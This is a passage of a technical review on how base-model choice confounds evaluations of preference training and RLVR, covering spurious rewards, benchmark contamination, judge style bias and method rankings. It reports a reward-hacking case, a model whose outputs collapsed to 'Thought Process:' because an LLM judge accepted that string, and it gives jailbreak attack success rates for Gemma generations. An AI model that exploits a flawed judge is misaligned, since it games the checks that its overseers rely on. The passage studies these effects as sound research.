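Sun, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice*, measured how much this matters. They trained each backbone with DPO, either on UltraFeedback's answers or on answers the backbone had written. The same preference model, PairRM, ranked both sets and also compared them directly, which shows whether a backbone already wrote better answers than the dataset's. Gains are in points of length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

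| Backbone | How often PairRM preferred the backbone's own answers | Gain from UltraFeedback answers | Gain from own answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 62% | +3.14 | +9.45 |
| Zephyr's SFT checkpoint | 40% | +12.65 | +5.58 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 35% | +1.83 | −0.56 |
| Phi-2 | 23% | +0.16 | −1.60 |

With the same method, data and benchmark, Zephyr's checkpoint gained four times as much as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Llama-3-8B-Instruct had room to improve, since it started at only 24.6% and gained three times as much when trained on its own answers, so headroom cannot explain the difference. Differences between the model families cannot fully explain it either, because Zephyr changed in the same way during training. After one round on UltraFeedback, PairRM scored Zephyr's own answers higher 66% of the time. A second round on UltraFeedback added 3.00 points, while a round on Zephyr's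 own answers added 12.51.

The starting model's ability relative to the dataset matters more than its release date, which is only a rough guide to that ability. Qwen2.5-1.5B is newer than Llama 3 but much smaller, and it still learned more from UltraFeedback than from its own answers. Other properties of the data matter besides its quality. Sun and colleagues also trained Zephyr's checkpoint on answers from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. This added only 5.41 points in the first round, less than half of what UltraFeedback added.

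Training on answers from a stronger model may not help a starting model that is already strong. *InCo-DPO* (2025) reports that Mistral-7B improved more with answers from the much larger Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct than with its own, but Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-it did better with their own answers than with another model's. The paper attributes this to a mismatch between the training text and what the starting model would normally write.

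The damage from weak data also depends on the training method. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) removed every UltraFeedback answer by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average over eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, but DPO on the same pairs raised it to 64.5. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) describes the same pattern with newer models. SFT on Qwen3-4B's answers made Qwen3-8B worse, but preference training on the same data did not.

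A model can learn from a pair of answers that are both worse than its own. In a small experiment by Geng and colleagues, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct normally put about 5.9 bold headings in a response. SFT on responses with three headings reduced this to 4.4, because the model copied them. DPO on pairs in which three headings were preferred to two raised it to 81.1, because the model learned to add headings rather than to match the preferred answer.

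This could affect comparisons between methods. MixDPO, for example, applies SFT to some of the preferred answers, which may help a weak starting model but hold back one that already writes better answers than those. This is a prediction from Geng's results, and the MixDPO experiments do not test it on a current model.

Replacing old answers with newer ones also appears not to be enough. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected new answers to UltraFeedback's prompts from 30 open models, including Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. They chose pairs by UltraFeedback's original rule and used them to train an SFT checkpoint of Llama-3.1-8B with DPO. The average gain over four benchmarks was 3.6 points, compared with 3.7 for the original pairs. When they paired the best answer to each prompt with the worst, the gain was 11.1 points. In this experiment, the gap in quality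 within each pair mattered far more than the age of the answers.

### Judges and reference answers

Benchmarks that compare responses with a fixed reference become less sensitive as models overtake that reference. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard both use reference answers from 2023 versions of GPT-4. Suppose win rates follow the Elo formula from chess, in which a model rated d points above the reference wins with probability

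1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A method that adds 100 rating points raises the win rate of a model level with the reference from 50% to 64%. If the model starts 400 points above the reference, the same rating gain raises its win rate from 91% to 95%. The measured gain therefore falls from 14 percentage points to 4, although the method adds the same number of rating points. The odds ratio is 1.78 in both cases, so it is a better measure of changes in win rate than percentage points, as long as the formula relating ratings to win rates roughly holds.

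Small models can already match these references. Sun and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on its own answers for two rounds, and it then won 50.6% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons against GPT-4 Turbo before length correction and 44.5% after. An 8-billion-parameter model from 2024 is unlikely to be as capable as GPT-4 Turbo, so the judge is probably rewarding something narrower than overall quality.

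In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) found that language model judges' overall scores largely reflect style. They had the judges rate responses to Arena-Hard's questions overall and for correctness, safety, completeness, conciseness and style. Across four judges, the style score had an average correlation of 0.999 with the overall score. Safety scores were nearly identical for most of the models tested. The team then edited the best-performing model's responses. Adding one important factual error to each response reduced the overall score by 13%, while making the tone sarcastic reduced it by 96%.

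Such a judge has trouble telling apart two polished responses when only one is correct or safe. As more base models learn the expected style, the scores could become less sensitive to differences in substance. Feuer and colleagues mostly tested fine-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B, so their results establish the bias but do not show that it gets worse with each generation. They also found that the reference answers and the judge's instructions affected scores more than the other design choices they varied.

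Simpler scorers can fail more badly. Chawla and colleagues repeated the AlignBeam test on Llama-3.1-8B with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the helper. The share of safe responses on AdvBench rose from 52.5% to 99.6% when scored by the automatic judge, but refusals fell from 17.5% to 7.1% when counted with the list of 22 phrases. The new helper declined politely in words that were not on the list. The cause was wording, not age, but a fixed list will also miss refusals from any future model that phrases them in a new way.

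### Training on the test task

A newer backbone may also gain less because its developers have already given it similar training. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, tested this with 56 base models of 70 million to 70 billion parameters. They used GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, and fitted this equation to the scores:

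A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

A is accuracy, C is the computation used in pre-training, α is the slope, c_e is the point at which scores begin to rise above guessing, r is the accuracy of guessing and ε is noise. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for older ones, so θ is the advantage of newer models over older ones that used the same amount of computation.

The newer models' advantage was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K. The team then fine-tuned every model on the same task data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. This reduced the advantage to 0.5 points on both benchmarks, which was no longer statistically significant, because the older models gained much more from the fine-tuning. Some of them had scored no better than guessing and improved by more than ten points.

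Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues conclude that the newer models' advantage came mostly from more training on the kinds of tasks being tested. For example, their developers had added instruction data to pre-training or chosen the pre-training mixture by its effect on benchmark scores. This differs from contamination, in which the training data contains the test questions. To test this explanation, the team fine-tuned copies of the older models and compared them with unmodified copies. The resulting gaps of 8.6 and 22.3 points were close to the original ones, and they disappeared when both groups were fine-tuned further.

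A new alignment method could show the same pattern. If its training data resemble the benchmark, part of its gain on an older base model may come from learning the form of the task, which a newer base model already learned in pre-training. Comparing the method with SFT on the same data would show how much. The study tested ordinary fine-tuning on knowledge and mathematics, so its numbers do not apply directly to preference training or safety.

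The result also gives some support to tests on older models. After equal fine-tuning, an older model did about as well as a newer one with the same pre-training computation, so a low starting score can make an old base model look more outdated than it is. But newer models of the same size often use more computation because they train on far more text, so the study does not imply that fine-tuning would bring Mistral-7B level with a current 8-billion-parameter model.

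### Newer models are not always safer

A newer model can start with a lower score on safety tests than its predecessor. In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) ran the same automated search for successful attacks on four generations of Google's open Gemma models. An attack succeeded if the model did not refuse and a judge model classified the response as harmful.

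| Model | Release year | Parameters | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2024 | 7 billion | 21.3% |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 9 billion | 19.0% |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 12 billion | 33.7% |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 31 billion | 12.3% |

Mitra ran the search three times on each model. Every run on Gemma 3 had a higher success rate than every run on Gemma 2 or Gemma 4, but three runs are too few to establish statistical significance. The models also got larger with each generation, so they differ in size as well as age.

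If the averages are right, a defence that halved the success rate would lower it by about 10 points on Gemma 2, 17 on Gemma 3 and 6 on Gemma 4. A team that moved from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3 to keep its tests current would have reported a larger gain. Moving on to Gemma 4 would have cut that gain by almost two-thirds, even though the defence halved the success rate on all three models.

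## How pre-training can produce a gain that the method did not

A starting model can supply most of a gain itself, so that a training method seems to work even though its training signal contains nothing useful. In the clearest example, which comes from RLVR, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li et al., 2025) replaced the check for correct answers with a coin flip, and a popular model still improved by 21.4 percentage points on a mathematics benchmark.

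### Rewards from a coin flip

Shao and colleagues trained the mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B several times, changing only the reward rule. They tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, where it scored 49.4% before these runs.

| Reward | What earned it | Gain on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The right final answer | +29.1 |
| Majority vote | The answer the model gave most often in 64 attempts before training | +27.1 |
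| Incorrect | A particular wrong answer that the model often gave | +24.1 |
| Random | A coin flip | +21.4 |
| Format | Any answer inside the required answer box | +13.8 |

Random rewards improved the untouched model almost three-quarters as much as correct rewards did, and correct rewards added only 7.7 points over random ones. A team that tried a new kind of reward on this model and reported a 20-point gain would have done slightly worse than random rewards.

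The team repeated the training on nine more models. The general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models also improved with most of the rewards. Llama and OLMo models mostly gained little from the meaningless rewards or got worse, and OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only when it was rewarded for correct answers.

Two published methods that need few or no correct answers also worked on Qwen models but often failed on the others. One trains a model on its own most common answers, and the other trains it on a single solved problem. Some of the failures may reflect poor tuning, because Shao's team did not retune the methods for each model and used the same solved problem throughout. Their one-problem run on Qwen2.5-7B reached 54.8% on MATH-500, while the checkpoint that the method's inventors released scored 71.2%.

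### How a meaningless reward can push a model in one direction

The training algorithm was GRPO, which is common in RLVR. For each question the model writes a group of responses, 16 in these experiments. Each response i receives a reward r_i of 0 or 1, and GRPO converts it into an advantage:

A_i = (r_i − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training raises the probability of the tokens in responses with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. When coin flips decide the reward, the average advantage is zero whatever the model writes, so the upward and downward pushes should cancel out. They should cancel even if most of the rewarded responses are right, because most of the penalised responses are then right too.

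They do not cancel exactly, because GRPO also limits how far each update can go. Let R be a token's probability under the model in training, divided by its probability under the version that wrote the response. For each token, GRPO maximises

min( R·A, clip(R, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)·A )

where clip keeps R between the two limits and ε was 0.2. Once R rises above 1.2, a positive advantage stops pushing it up, but a negative one still pushes it down. Below 0.8 the opposite happens. With random rewards, the pushes cancel while R is between 0.8 and 1.2, and outside that range the remaining push leads back towards it.

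The upper limit affects likely and unlikely tokens differently. A token with a probability of 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 to hit the limit, which is impossible, so the downward push never applies to it. For a token with a probability of 0.02, the push starts at 0.024. Likely tokens can therefore become more likely, while unlikely ones keep getting pushed back. After enough updates, the model does more of what it already tended to do.

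This helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B because the model was more accurate when it wrote code. In 65% of its MATH-500 responses, it wrote Python code and predicted the output itself, since it could not run the code. It got 60.9% of these problems right, but only 28.0% of the problems it answered in words alone. (One table in the paper gives 35.0% for the second figure, but 28.0% fits the overall score.) During training with random rewards, the share of responses with code rose to as much as 95.6%.

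Several experiments support this account. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each response with a sentence about using Python, its score rose by 15.0 points. The same sentence lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by 21.6 points, because that model lacked the skill of solving problems with Python. Qwen2.5-7B wrote code in 92.2% of its responses but did much better without it, and almost all of its improvement came from problems on which it stopped writing code. When the team removed the effect of clipping from Qwen2.5-Math-7B's training, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, though some runs improved a lot by chance.

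The code habit can't be the whole explanation. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had each stayed the same, raising the share of responses with code from 65% to 95.6% would have added only about 10 points, half the observed gain. Shao's team also tried rewarding responses only if they contained no Python. The format reward then stopped helping, but the incorrect-answer reward worked as well as before on MATH-500. The model must have had other habits that training could strengthen, and the team suggests that avoiding repetition was one.

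The role of clipping is also in dispute. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives limits on how large its effect can be and concludes that clipping provides no meaningful learning signal under random rewards. In their analysis, clipping makes a model's responses less varied, which does not by itself make them more accurate. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, so these gains may be less specific to Qwen than the first experiments suggested.

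### Memorised problems

The problems in MATH-500 come from a dataset that has been public since 2021. A model pre-trained on these problems and their solutions could improve its score by recalling answers more reliably. Even random rewards, which contain no answers, could produce this improvement if the right answer is already a likely continuation.

*Reasoning or Memorization?*, a paper by a team from Fudan University, tested models for contamination by showing them the first 60% of each problem and letting them continue. A model that has never seen a problem can rarely guess the rest of it word for word. The table gives the percentage of problems that each model completed exactly.

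| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the correct final answer to 53.6% of the cut-off MATH-500 problems, compared with 2.4% for Llama-3.1-8B. It completed a fifth of the problems from the 2024 AIME, an American school mathematics contest, but none from the 2025 contest, which took place after the model's release. This pattern is hard to explain without contamination.

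Random rewards help much less on problems that the model can't have memorised. In experiments by Shao and colleagues, random rewards added 10.2 points on AIME 2024, compared with 15.3 for correct rewards. On AIME 2025, correct rewards had a clear advantage, and every other type of reward changed the score by between −0.4 and +4.5 points. Each contest has only 30 problems, so these results are noisy.

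The Fudan team also generated new arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, and trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on calculations with five or ten steps. With correct rewards, the model improved steadily and ended up better than the best of 16 attempts by the original model. With random rewards, training was unstable and gave no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers made performance collapse. The team concluded that the gains on MATH-500 come from contamination rather than Qwen's mathematical strength, since a strong model should have benefited on clean problems too.

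That conclusion is a little too strong. Besides being new, the problems differ from MATH-500 in that they are long calculations with awkward decimal answers, and writing code may not help much when the model has to work out the output itself. The correct rewards were also more informative than usual, because they gave partial credit for close answers.

In *Spurious Rewards Paradox*, Yan, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for memorisation in a version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on incorrect rewards. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a text is more predictable to the model. As training went on, perplexity fell for the answers to MATH-500 problems but rose for the full text, problem included. In Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B, it rose for both. This suggests that training strengthened a direct link from problem to answer in Qwen without improving its handling of mathematical text.

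They then built a detector for signs of memorisation and weakened a small group of neurons whenever it fired. They tested this on 128 MATH-500 problems that the model had got wrong before training and right afterwards. The detector fired 79 times, and weakening the neurons made the model get 19 of the problems (15%) wrong again. The detector never fired on the 30 problems from AIME 2025 or on 100 from LiveMathBench. Recall therefore caused at least some of the gain, but this test doesn't show that it caused most of it.

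### Prompts and answer formats

A model can also score higher after training because it has learned to present its answers the way the test expects. Part of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's improvement seems to come from overcoming an unsuitable prompt. In *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, a blog post on the same research, the model scored 19.4 points higher on MATH-500 with an irrelevant prompt than with Qwen's default prompt. Without any training, the change of prompt matched most of the gain from random rewards.

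The Fudan team also found that putting questions into Qwen's official chat template sharply lowered the base model's score, and that much of the apparent gain from reinforcement learning only returned the model to the score it had reached without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found discrepancies between the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao's team, and official or standardised results. If a paper underestimates the starting score, it overstates the gain by the same amount.

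The program that reads the answers can also create a gain. In *Same Answer, New Box*, Lyu (2026) studied released 7-billion-parameter models that other groups had trained on mathematics with correct rewards. Some evaluation programs look for the final answer only inside a box, or look there first. Before training, the models mostly stated their answers in ordinary text. After training, they boxed many more answers, so the programs found more correct ones even when the answers had not changed.

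Lyu scored the same saved responses with a program that reads answers in either place. On three multiple-choice benchmarks outside mathematics, the average gain fell from 22.5 points to 4.0, so 82% of the reported gain came from the format. One of the four pairs of models started from Mistral-7B-v0.1, so this problem affects older base models too. For a 32-billion-parameter pair with a different training recipe, almost none of the gain came from the format.

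This kind of scoring error probably explains little of the MATH-500 result, because the models in Lyu's study boxed nearly all their answers to ordinary mathematics problems before and after training. It matters more for claims that training on mathematics also improves a model on other subjects.

### Two checkpoints with identical training data

When two models react differently to random rewards, the cause could be the models themselves or the responses they write during training. Stronger models write more correct responses, so they write fewer wrong ones that a coin flip could reward. Chen, Li and colleagues argue that random rewards therefore do stronger models less harm and are more likely to benefit them.

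Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, separated the two causes using two checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B. The first was taken at the end of pre-training, after about 3.9 trillion tokens, and the second after another 5 billion tokens of mid-training. Each checkpoint wrote a set of responses, and the team trained both checkpoints on each set with identical random rewards. They ran each combination 16 times and tested the models on newly generated arithmetic word problems.

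| Responses written by | Checkpoint trained | Starting score | Average gain | Best final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | Earlier | 2.5% | +0.6 | 9.5% |
| Earlier | Later | 13.5% | +4.5 | 80.0% |
| Later | Earlier | 2.5% | +2.9 | 14.0% |
| Later | Later | 13.5% | +13.7 | 57.0% |

The later checkpoint gained more from both sets of responses. The data and rewards were identical within each set, so the difference must come from the checkpoint. The two checkpoints have the same architecture and size, and the later one had only about 0.1% more training, though on carefully selected data.

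The evidence is weaker for the responses written by the earlier checkpoint. The run that reached 80.0% accounts for nearly all of the average gain of 4.5 points, and the other 15 runs gained about 0.4 points on average. For the responses written by the later checkpoint, the average gain would still be almost 12 points without the best run.

A further experiment makes it hard to attribute these gains to memorised problems. Mao and colleagues trained a checkpoint from later in mid-training on data in which they had replaced the questions with random tokens, so there was no problem to recall. When the prompt still included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, random rewards raised the checkpoint's score from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, the score always stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The instruction was apparently enough to bring out skills the model already had,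 and some of the random updates then strengthened them.

These gains appeared and disappeared during mid-training. When each of twelve mid-training checkpoints generated its own responses, random rewards changed the average score by between −11.8 and +26.8 points, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10 points. This may help explain why the finished OLMo 2 model gained so little from random rewards in the experiments by Shao's team, although those experiments also used a different test.

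Models with the same starting score can gain very different amounts from the same training method. Two OLMo checkpoints both scored 3.5% on the arithmetic problems before training with correct rewards. After training, the best run from one scored 8.5% and the best run from the other scored 55%, a gain about ten times as large.

The experiments suggest that several of these explanations are partly right. Contamination is well established for Qwen 2.5 on MATH-500, as is the model's sensitivity to prompts, but neither explains the OLMo 2 results on new problems. In each case, the model was already capable of scoring higher than it did before the training, and even a poor training signal was sometimes enough to raise its score.

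### Why a newer base model is not enough

Replacing an outdated base model with a newer one would not have prevented this mistake, because what the models had learned in pre-training mattered more than their release dates. Qwen 2.5 (September 2024) gave the misleading result, although it was newer and more popular than Llama 3.1 (July 2024). Tests on Llama 3.1 and on OLMo 2 (November 2024), the newest of the three, exposed the mistake.

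Moving to the next generation of Qwen would have helped only partly. Yan and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, released in April 2025, on incorrect rewards. Its scores started high and still rose substantially, while those of Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo 2 7B stayed low. Qwen3-8B could complete problems from their opening words, though it showed weaker signs of memorisation than Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and in one of the internal tests it looked more like Llama and OLMo. The team did not test it with random rewards.

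A newer base model can make contamination worse if the benchmark stays the same. AIME 2025 was a clean test for Qwen 2.5 because the contest took place after the model's release. The training data of a 2026 model may include the problems and many published solutions. An advantage of older base models is that more benchmarks were published after their release. A team that switches to a newer base model therefore needs to check its benchmarks for contamination again.

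Newer base models may also have more hidden ability that training can bring out, because mid-training has become common. The OLMo 2 experiments suggest that a small amount of mid-training can add such ability, but they also show that the effect is erratic. Testing a method on a second base model is most useful if that model comes from a different family, because a newer model from the same developer may have been trained on much of the same data.

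### From mathematics to honesty and safety

These experiments used mathematics, code and simple lookup tasks, where a program can check the answer. None of them trained a model to be honest or to refuse harmful requests. How much of the finding carries over to that kind of training depends on the method and on how the benchmark is scored.

The clipping explanation applies to GRPO and similar algorithms but not to DPO, which most of the preference papers in the earlier table use in some form. Suppose a coin flip decides which response in each pair counts as the preferred one. Let m be the difference in square brackets in the DPO loss, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards one response and away from the other. The expected loss is then

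−½ log σ(βm) − ½ log σ(−βm)

This is smallest when m is 0, its value before training. On average, DPO with random labels therefore doesn't push the model to change its preferences, although the model could still shift somewhat by fitting the particular labels it received. A gain like the one on MATH-500 seems much less likely with DPO, but none of these studies tested this.

Contamination could also affect safety benchmarks. AdvBench and HarmBench are fixed, public lists of harmful requests, and a recent model may have seen them together with examples of refusals. A training method could then appear to teach refusal in general when it mainly helps the model recognise those requests. This risk is plausible but not established. Researchers could test for it by giving models the first part of each request, as the Fudan team did with mathematics problems, and checking whether they can complete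 the rest.

Answer formats can also distort safety scores. The list of refusal phrases in the AlignBeam tests missed real refusals, and a method could seem to improve safety by teaching a model to use the listed phrases.

Honesty and safety training often relies on language models as judges, which introduces errors. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviewed 58 studies of faulty rewards in RLVR and found that the kind of error matters more than how often it occurs. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to exploit can ruin it. In one study with a language model as the judge, 94% of the trained model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", because the judge accepted them as a correct answer.

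The damage from such an error depends partly on what the starting model already tends to write. In another study in the review, researchers deliberately rewarded wrong answers that contained a particular word. Accuracy fell to 0.6% when the word was "python", compared with 85.6% for normal training. When the word was the opening "Certainly", accuracy levelled off at 64.3%. The damage was greater when the model already used the word often and when using it brought a larger reward. A safety judge that wrongly approves a stock phrase could therefore do little harm to one starting model and a lot to another that already uses the phrase often.

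Models also differ in how well they tolerate random errors in their training rewards. Gupta and Joshi cite experiments in which Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed for 40% of the questions, compared with 75.9% without errors. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when only 30% were reversed. Labels for honesty are often uncertain, and a team that tested its honesty training only on Qwen 2.5 could easily conclude that labelling errors hardly matter.

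## Whether method rankings hold across models

Readers can still use a test on an older model to choose between two methods, as long as the methods rank in the same order on newer models. But the order can change, because methods use the starting model in different ways. The most striking reversal so far came from changing the model's size, not its age, and part of that reversal depends on the scoring rule.

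### How DPO and SimPO use the starting model

For one preference pair, the two losses are:

DPO: L = −log σ( β log[π(y_w|x) / π_ref(y_w|x)] − β log[π(y_l|x) / π_ref(y_l|x)] )

SimPO: L = −log σ( (β/|y_w|) log π(y_w|x) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l|x) − γ )

The symbols shared with the DPO loss mean the same here, with y_w the preferred response and y_l the rejected one. In SimPO, |y_w| and |y_l| are the lengths of the responses in tokens, so each term is β times the average log-probability per token. γ is the margin by which the preferred response's term should exceed the rejected one's. SimPO has no reference model to stay close to, so its β only scales the difference between the two average log-probabilities.

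When DPO training starts, the model and the reference are identical. Both log ratios are zero, so every pair has the same loss and the same weight. In SimPO, a pair's weight depends on the starting model's own probabilities from the first step, so two starting models can learn different amounts from the same pair. Let d be the average log-probability of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. The pair's weight is proportional to σ(γ − βd). With β = 2 and γ = 1, the weight is 0.50 for a model with d = 0.5 and 0.88 for one with d = −0.5.

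The reference affects DPO later, by changing the model that training moves towards. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024), which introduced a rival method of that name, analysed what happens when annotators disagree. If 60% of them prefer response A to response B and β is 0.1, the best model under the DPO loss multiplies the reference's odds of A over B by (0.6/0.4)^(1/0.1), or about 58. A model that starts out favouring B by 20 to 1 therefore ends up favouring A by about 3 to 1, but one that starts out favouring B by 100 to 1 still favours it by about 1.7 to 1. Such lopsided starting odds are common for whole responses, because a response's probability is the product of hundreds of token probabilities.

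DPO adds up log-probabilities over all the tokens in a response and relies on the reference model to offset the effect of length, whereas SimPO divides the sum by length. Meng and colleagues removed parts of SimPO one at a time. Without the division by length, its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 9.6 points on Mistral-7B Base and 13.0 on Mistral-7B Instruct. Without the margin γ, it fell by 4.7 points on Base but only 1.2 on Instruct, so the margin contributed about four times as much on Base.

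The best settings also depend on the starting model. Meng's team found that a small β worked better on Mistral-7B Base, while a β as high as 10 worked better in some other set-ups, such as Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They suspect that staying close to a weak reference model does little good. Ethayarajh and colleagues similarly recommend a larger β for KTO when the starting model is strong.

### A ranking that reversed with size

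Li ran about 240 training runs on the Instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 at four sizes, using the same code for every method. The main comparison covered eight algorithms: SFT, DPO, SimPO, IPO, KTO and three versions of GRPO. IPO replaces DPO's logistic loss with a squared one, and KTO learns from single responses marked good or bad. The study took about 235 GPU-hours and cost roughly $705.

All the methods trained on problems from GSM8K's training set, and the main test was GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. SFT used the dataset's own solutions, while the preference methods used pairs of model-written responses. The table gives accuracy in percent. The last column uses a more flexible rule for finding the answer in a response.

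| Method | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | 7B, flexible rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 19.6 | 31.2 | 10.7 | 75.8 | not reported |
| SFT | 34.0 | 54.4 | 18.4 | 76.4 | 80.3 |
| DPO | 34.0 | 49.1 | 14.4 | 83.9 | 85.0 |
| IPO | 34.5 | 52.2 | not run | 81.4 | 83.1 |
| KTO | 33.8 | 51.2 | 15.3 | 80.2 | 82.5 |
| SimPO | 26.1 | 38.7 | 6.9 | 85.8 | 81.0 |
| SGRPO (the best GRPO version) | 32.5 | 58.0 | not run | not run | not run |

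Among the five methods other than SGRPO, SFT ranked first and SimPO last at 1.5 billion parameters, and their positions were reversed at 7 billion. Nine of the ten pairwise comparisons changed direction; the exception was IPO, which beat KTO at both sizes. Someone who had tested only the smaller model would have chosen SFT over SimPO, but on the larger model SFT added 0.6 points and SimPO added 10.0.

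SGRPO performed best at 1.5 billion parameters. Li did not run it on the two larger models because each run needed two GPUs, so its rank on those models is unknown.

The training data may explain why SFT fell behind. A model that solved 31% of the problems could learn a lot from GSM8K's own solutions, but one that already solved 76% could learn much less. Li did not test this explanation. In the UltraFeedback experiments by Geng's team, SFT on weaker answers similarly made a strong model worse, while DPO on the same data helped slightly.

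### How much of the reversal is real

SimPO's first place at 7 billion parameters depends on the scoring rule. The strict rule in Li's evaluation software looks for the answer after a set marker, while the flexible rule takes the last number in the response. Under the flexible rule, DPO comes first and SimPO fourth. Neither rule is clearly better, since the strict rule misses correct answers in the wrong format and the flexible rule misses correct answers followed by other numbers. SimPO's lower score under the flexible rule is probably due to such missed answers.

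By the higher of each method's two scores for each model, SimPO answered at least 85.8% of the problems correctly and DPO at least 85.0%, so the two were about level. Two differences between the models hold under either rule. SimPO trailed DPO by 10 points on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, much more than on the 7-billion one. SFT led DPO by 5 points on the smaller model but trailed it by 5 to 7 on the larger.

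The results at 3 billion parameters mostly reflect answer format. Before training, that model scored 10.7% under the strict scoring rule and 62.9% under the flexible one. In Li's original run, SFT raised the strict score by 7 points but lowered the flexible score by 19, so whether SFT appears to help depends on the rule.

This also weakens Li's argument that LoRA could not explain the reversal. The main comparison used LoRA only at 7 billion parameters, and the supporting check at 3 billion used strict scores, which did not count most of that model's correct answers.

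Random variation also makes the rankings less certain. A software fault gave the training data the same order in every run, so repeating a run with a new random seed usually produced an identical model. Li fixed the fault and repeated the runs at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. SimPO's score on the 1.5-billion-parameter model fell from 43.4% to an average of 38.7%. Li did not repeat the runs at 7 billion parameters, where each method effectively has one run. SimPO's strict lead of 2.0 points over DPO on the largest model is only about 1.4 standard errors, even before allowing for variation between runs.

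SimPO's poor results on small models may also come from its settings. Li used β = 0.1 and γ = 0.5, but Meng's team recommends a β between 2.0 and 2.5. With β = 2 and γ = 1, a pair's weight falls from 0.73 to 0.27 as d rises from 0 to 1, so the pair affects training much less once the model clearly favours the better response. With Li's settings, the weight falls only from 0.62 to 0.60, so pairs that the model already ranks correctly still affect training almost as much.

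Li also used the same learning rate for every method, although Ethayarajh and colleagues found that KTO usually works best at 2 to 10 times DPO's rate. Identical settings make an experiment easy to interpret, but they can favour the methods they suit.

In a separate experiment, Li compared DPO with 19 variants on the 1.5-billion-parameter model, training each five times. After correction for the number of comparisons, no variant scored significantly higher than DPO, and SimPO scored significantly lower, by 11.5 points. The other variants may still differ from DPO, because the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference of 1 or 2 points. Even the 4.1-point lead of ORPO, which combines SFT and preference training in one loss, was not significant (p = 0.013, against a corrected threshold of 0.0026). Li also reports that 12 of the 20 methods ended with identical losses in all five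 runs, which is hard to reconcile with the variation in their scores.

The methods barely differed on other tasks. On MATH, a harder mathematics benchmark, the scores of five methods at 1.5 billion parameters were within 0.54 points of each other. That is less than the standard error of a single score, so their order is not meaningful. Averages over three general reasoning tests differed by 0.47 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.71 at 7 billion.

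The reversal was found on one benchmark and in one generation of one model family, so it shows that a ranking can change with the base model, but not that the model's age causes the change.

### Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B

The survey by Liu and colleagues allows a comparison between model families. They tested nine preference methods on the four SimPO set-ups and averaged the scores from six tests. Meng and colleagues had already compared the same nine methods on the same models with AlpacaEval 2.

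The table gives Spearman rank correlations calculated from the two sets of results. A value of 1 means that two backbones put the methods in the same order, 0 means the orders are unrelated, and −1 means one order is the reverse of the other. With nine methods, unrelated rankings would produce a correlation of 0.7 or higher, or −0.7 or lower, about one time in twenty.

| Backbones compared | Average of six tests | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected |
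|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B Base and Llama-3-8B Base | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| Mistral-7B Instruct and Llama-3-8B Instruct | 0.06 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-7B Base and Instruct | −0.14 | 0.81 |
| Llama-3-8B Base and Instruct | −0.86 | 0.83 |

Rankings on AlpacaEval 2 were fairly consistent across models, and SimPO came first on all four. In *ConfPO* (2025), which proposes another preference method, a retrained SimPO again beat KTO on all four. On the six-test average, each model had a different winner. ORPO led on Mistral-7B Base, and SLiC-HF, an older ranking method, led on Llama-3-8B Base. Liu and colleagues describe ORPO as the best on both Base models, but their table puts it fourth on Llama-3-8B Base. DPO and a variant with a length penalty tied for first on Mistral-7B Instruct, and RRHF, another ranking method, led on Llama-3-8B Instruct.

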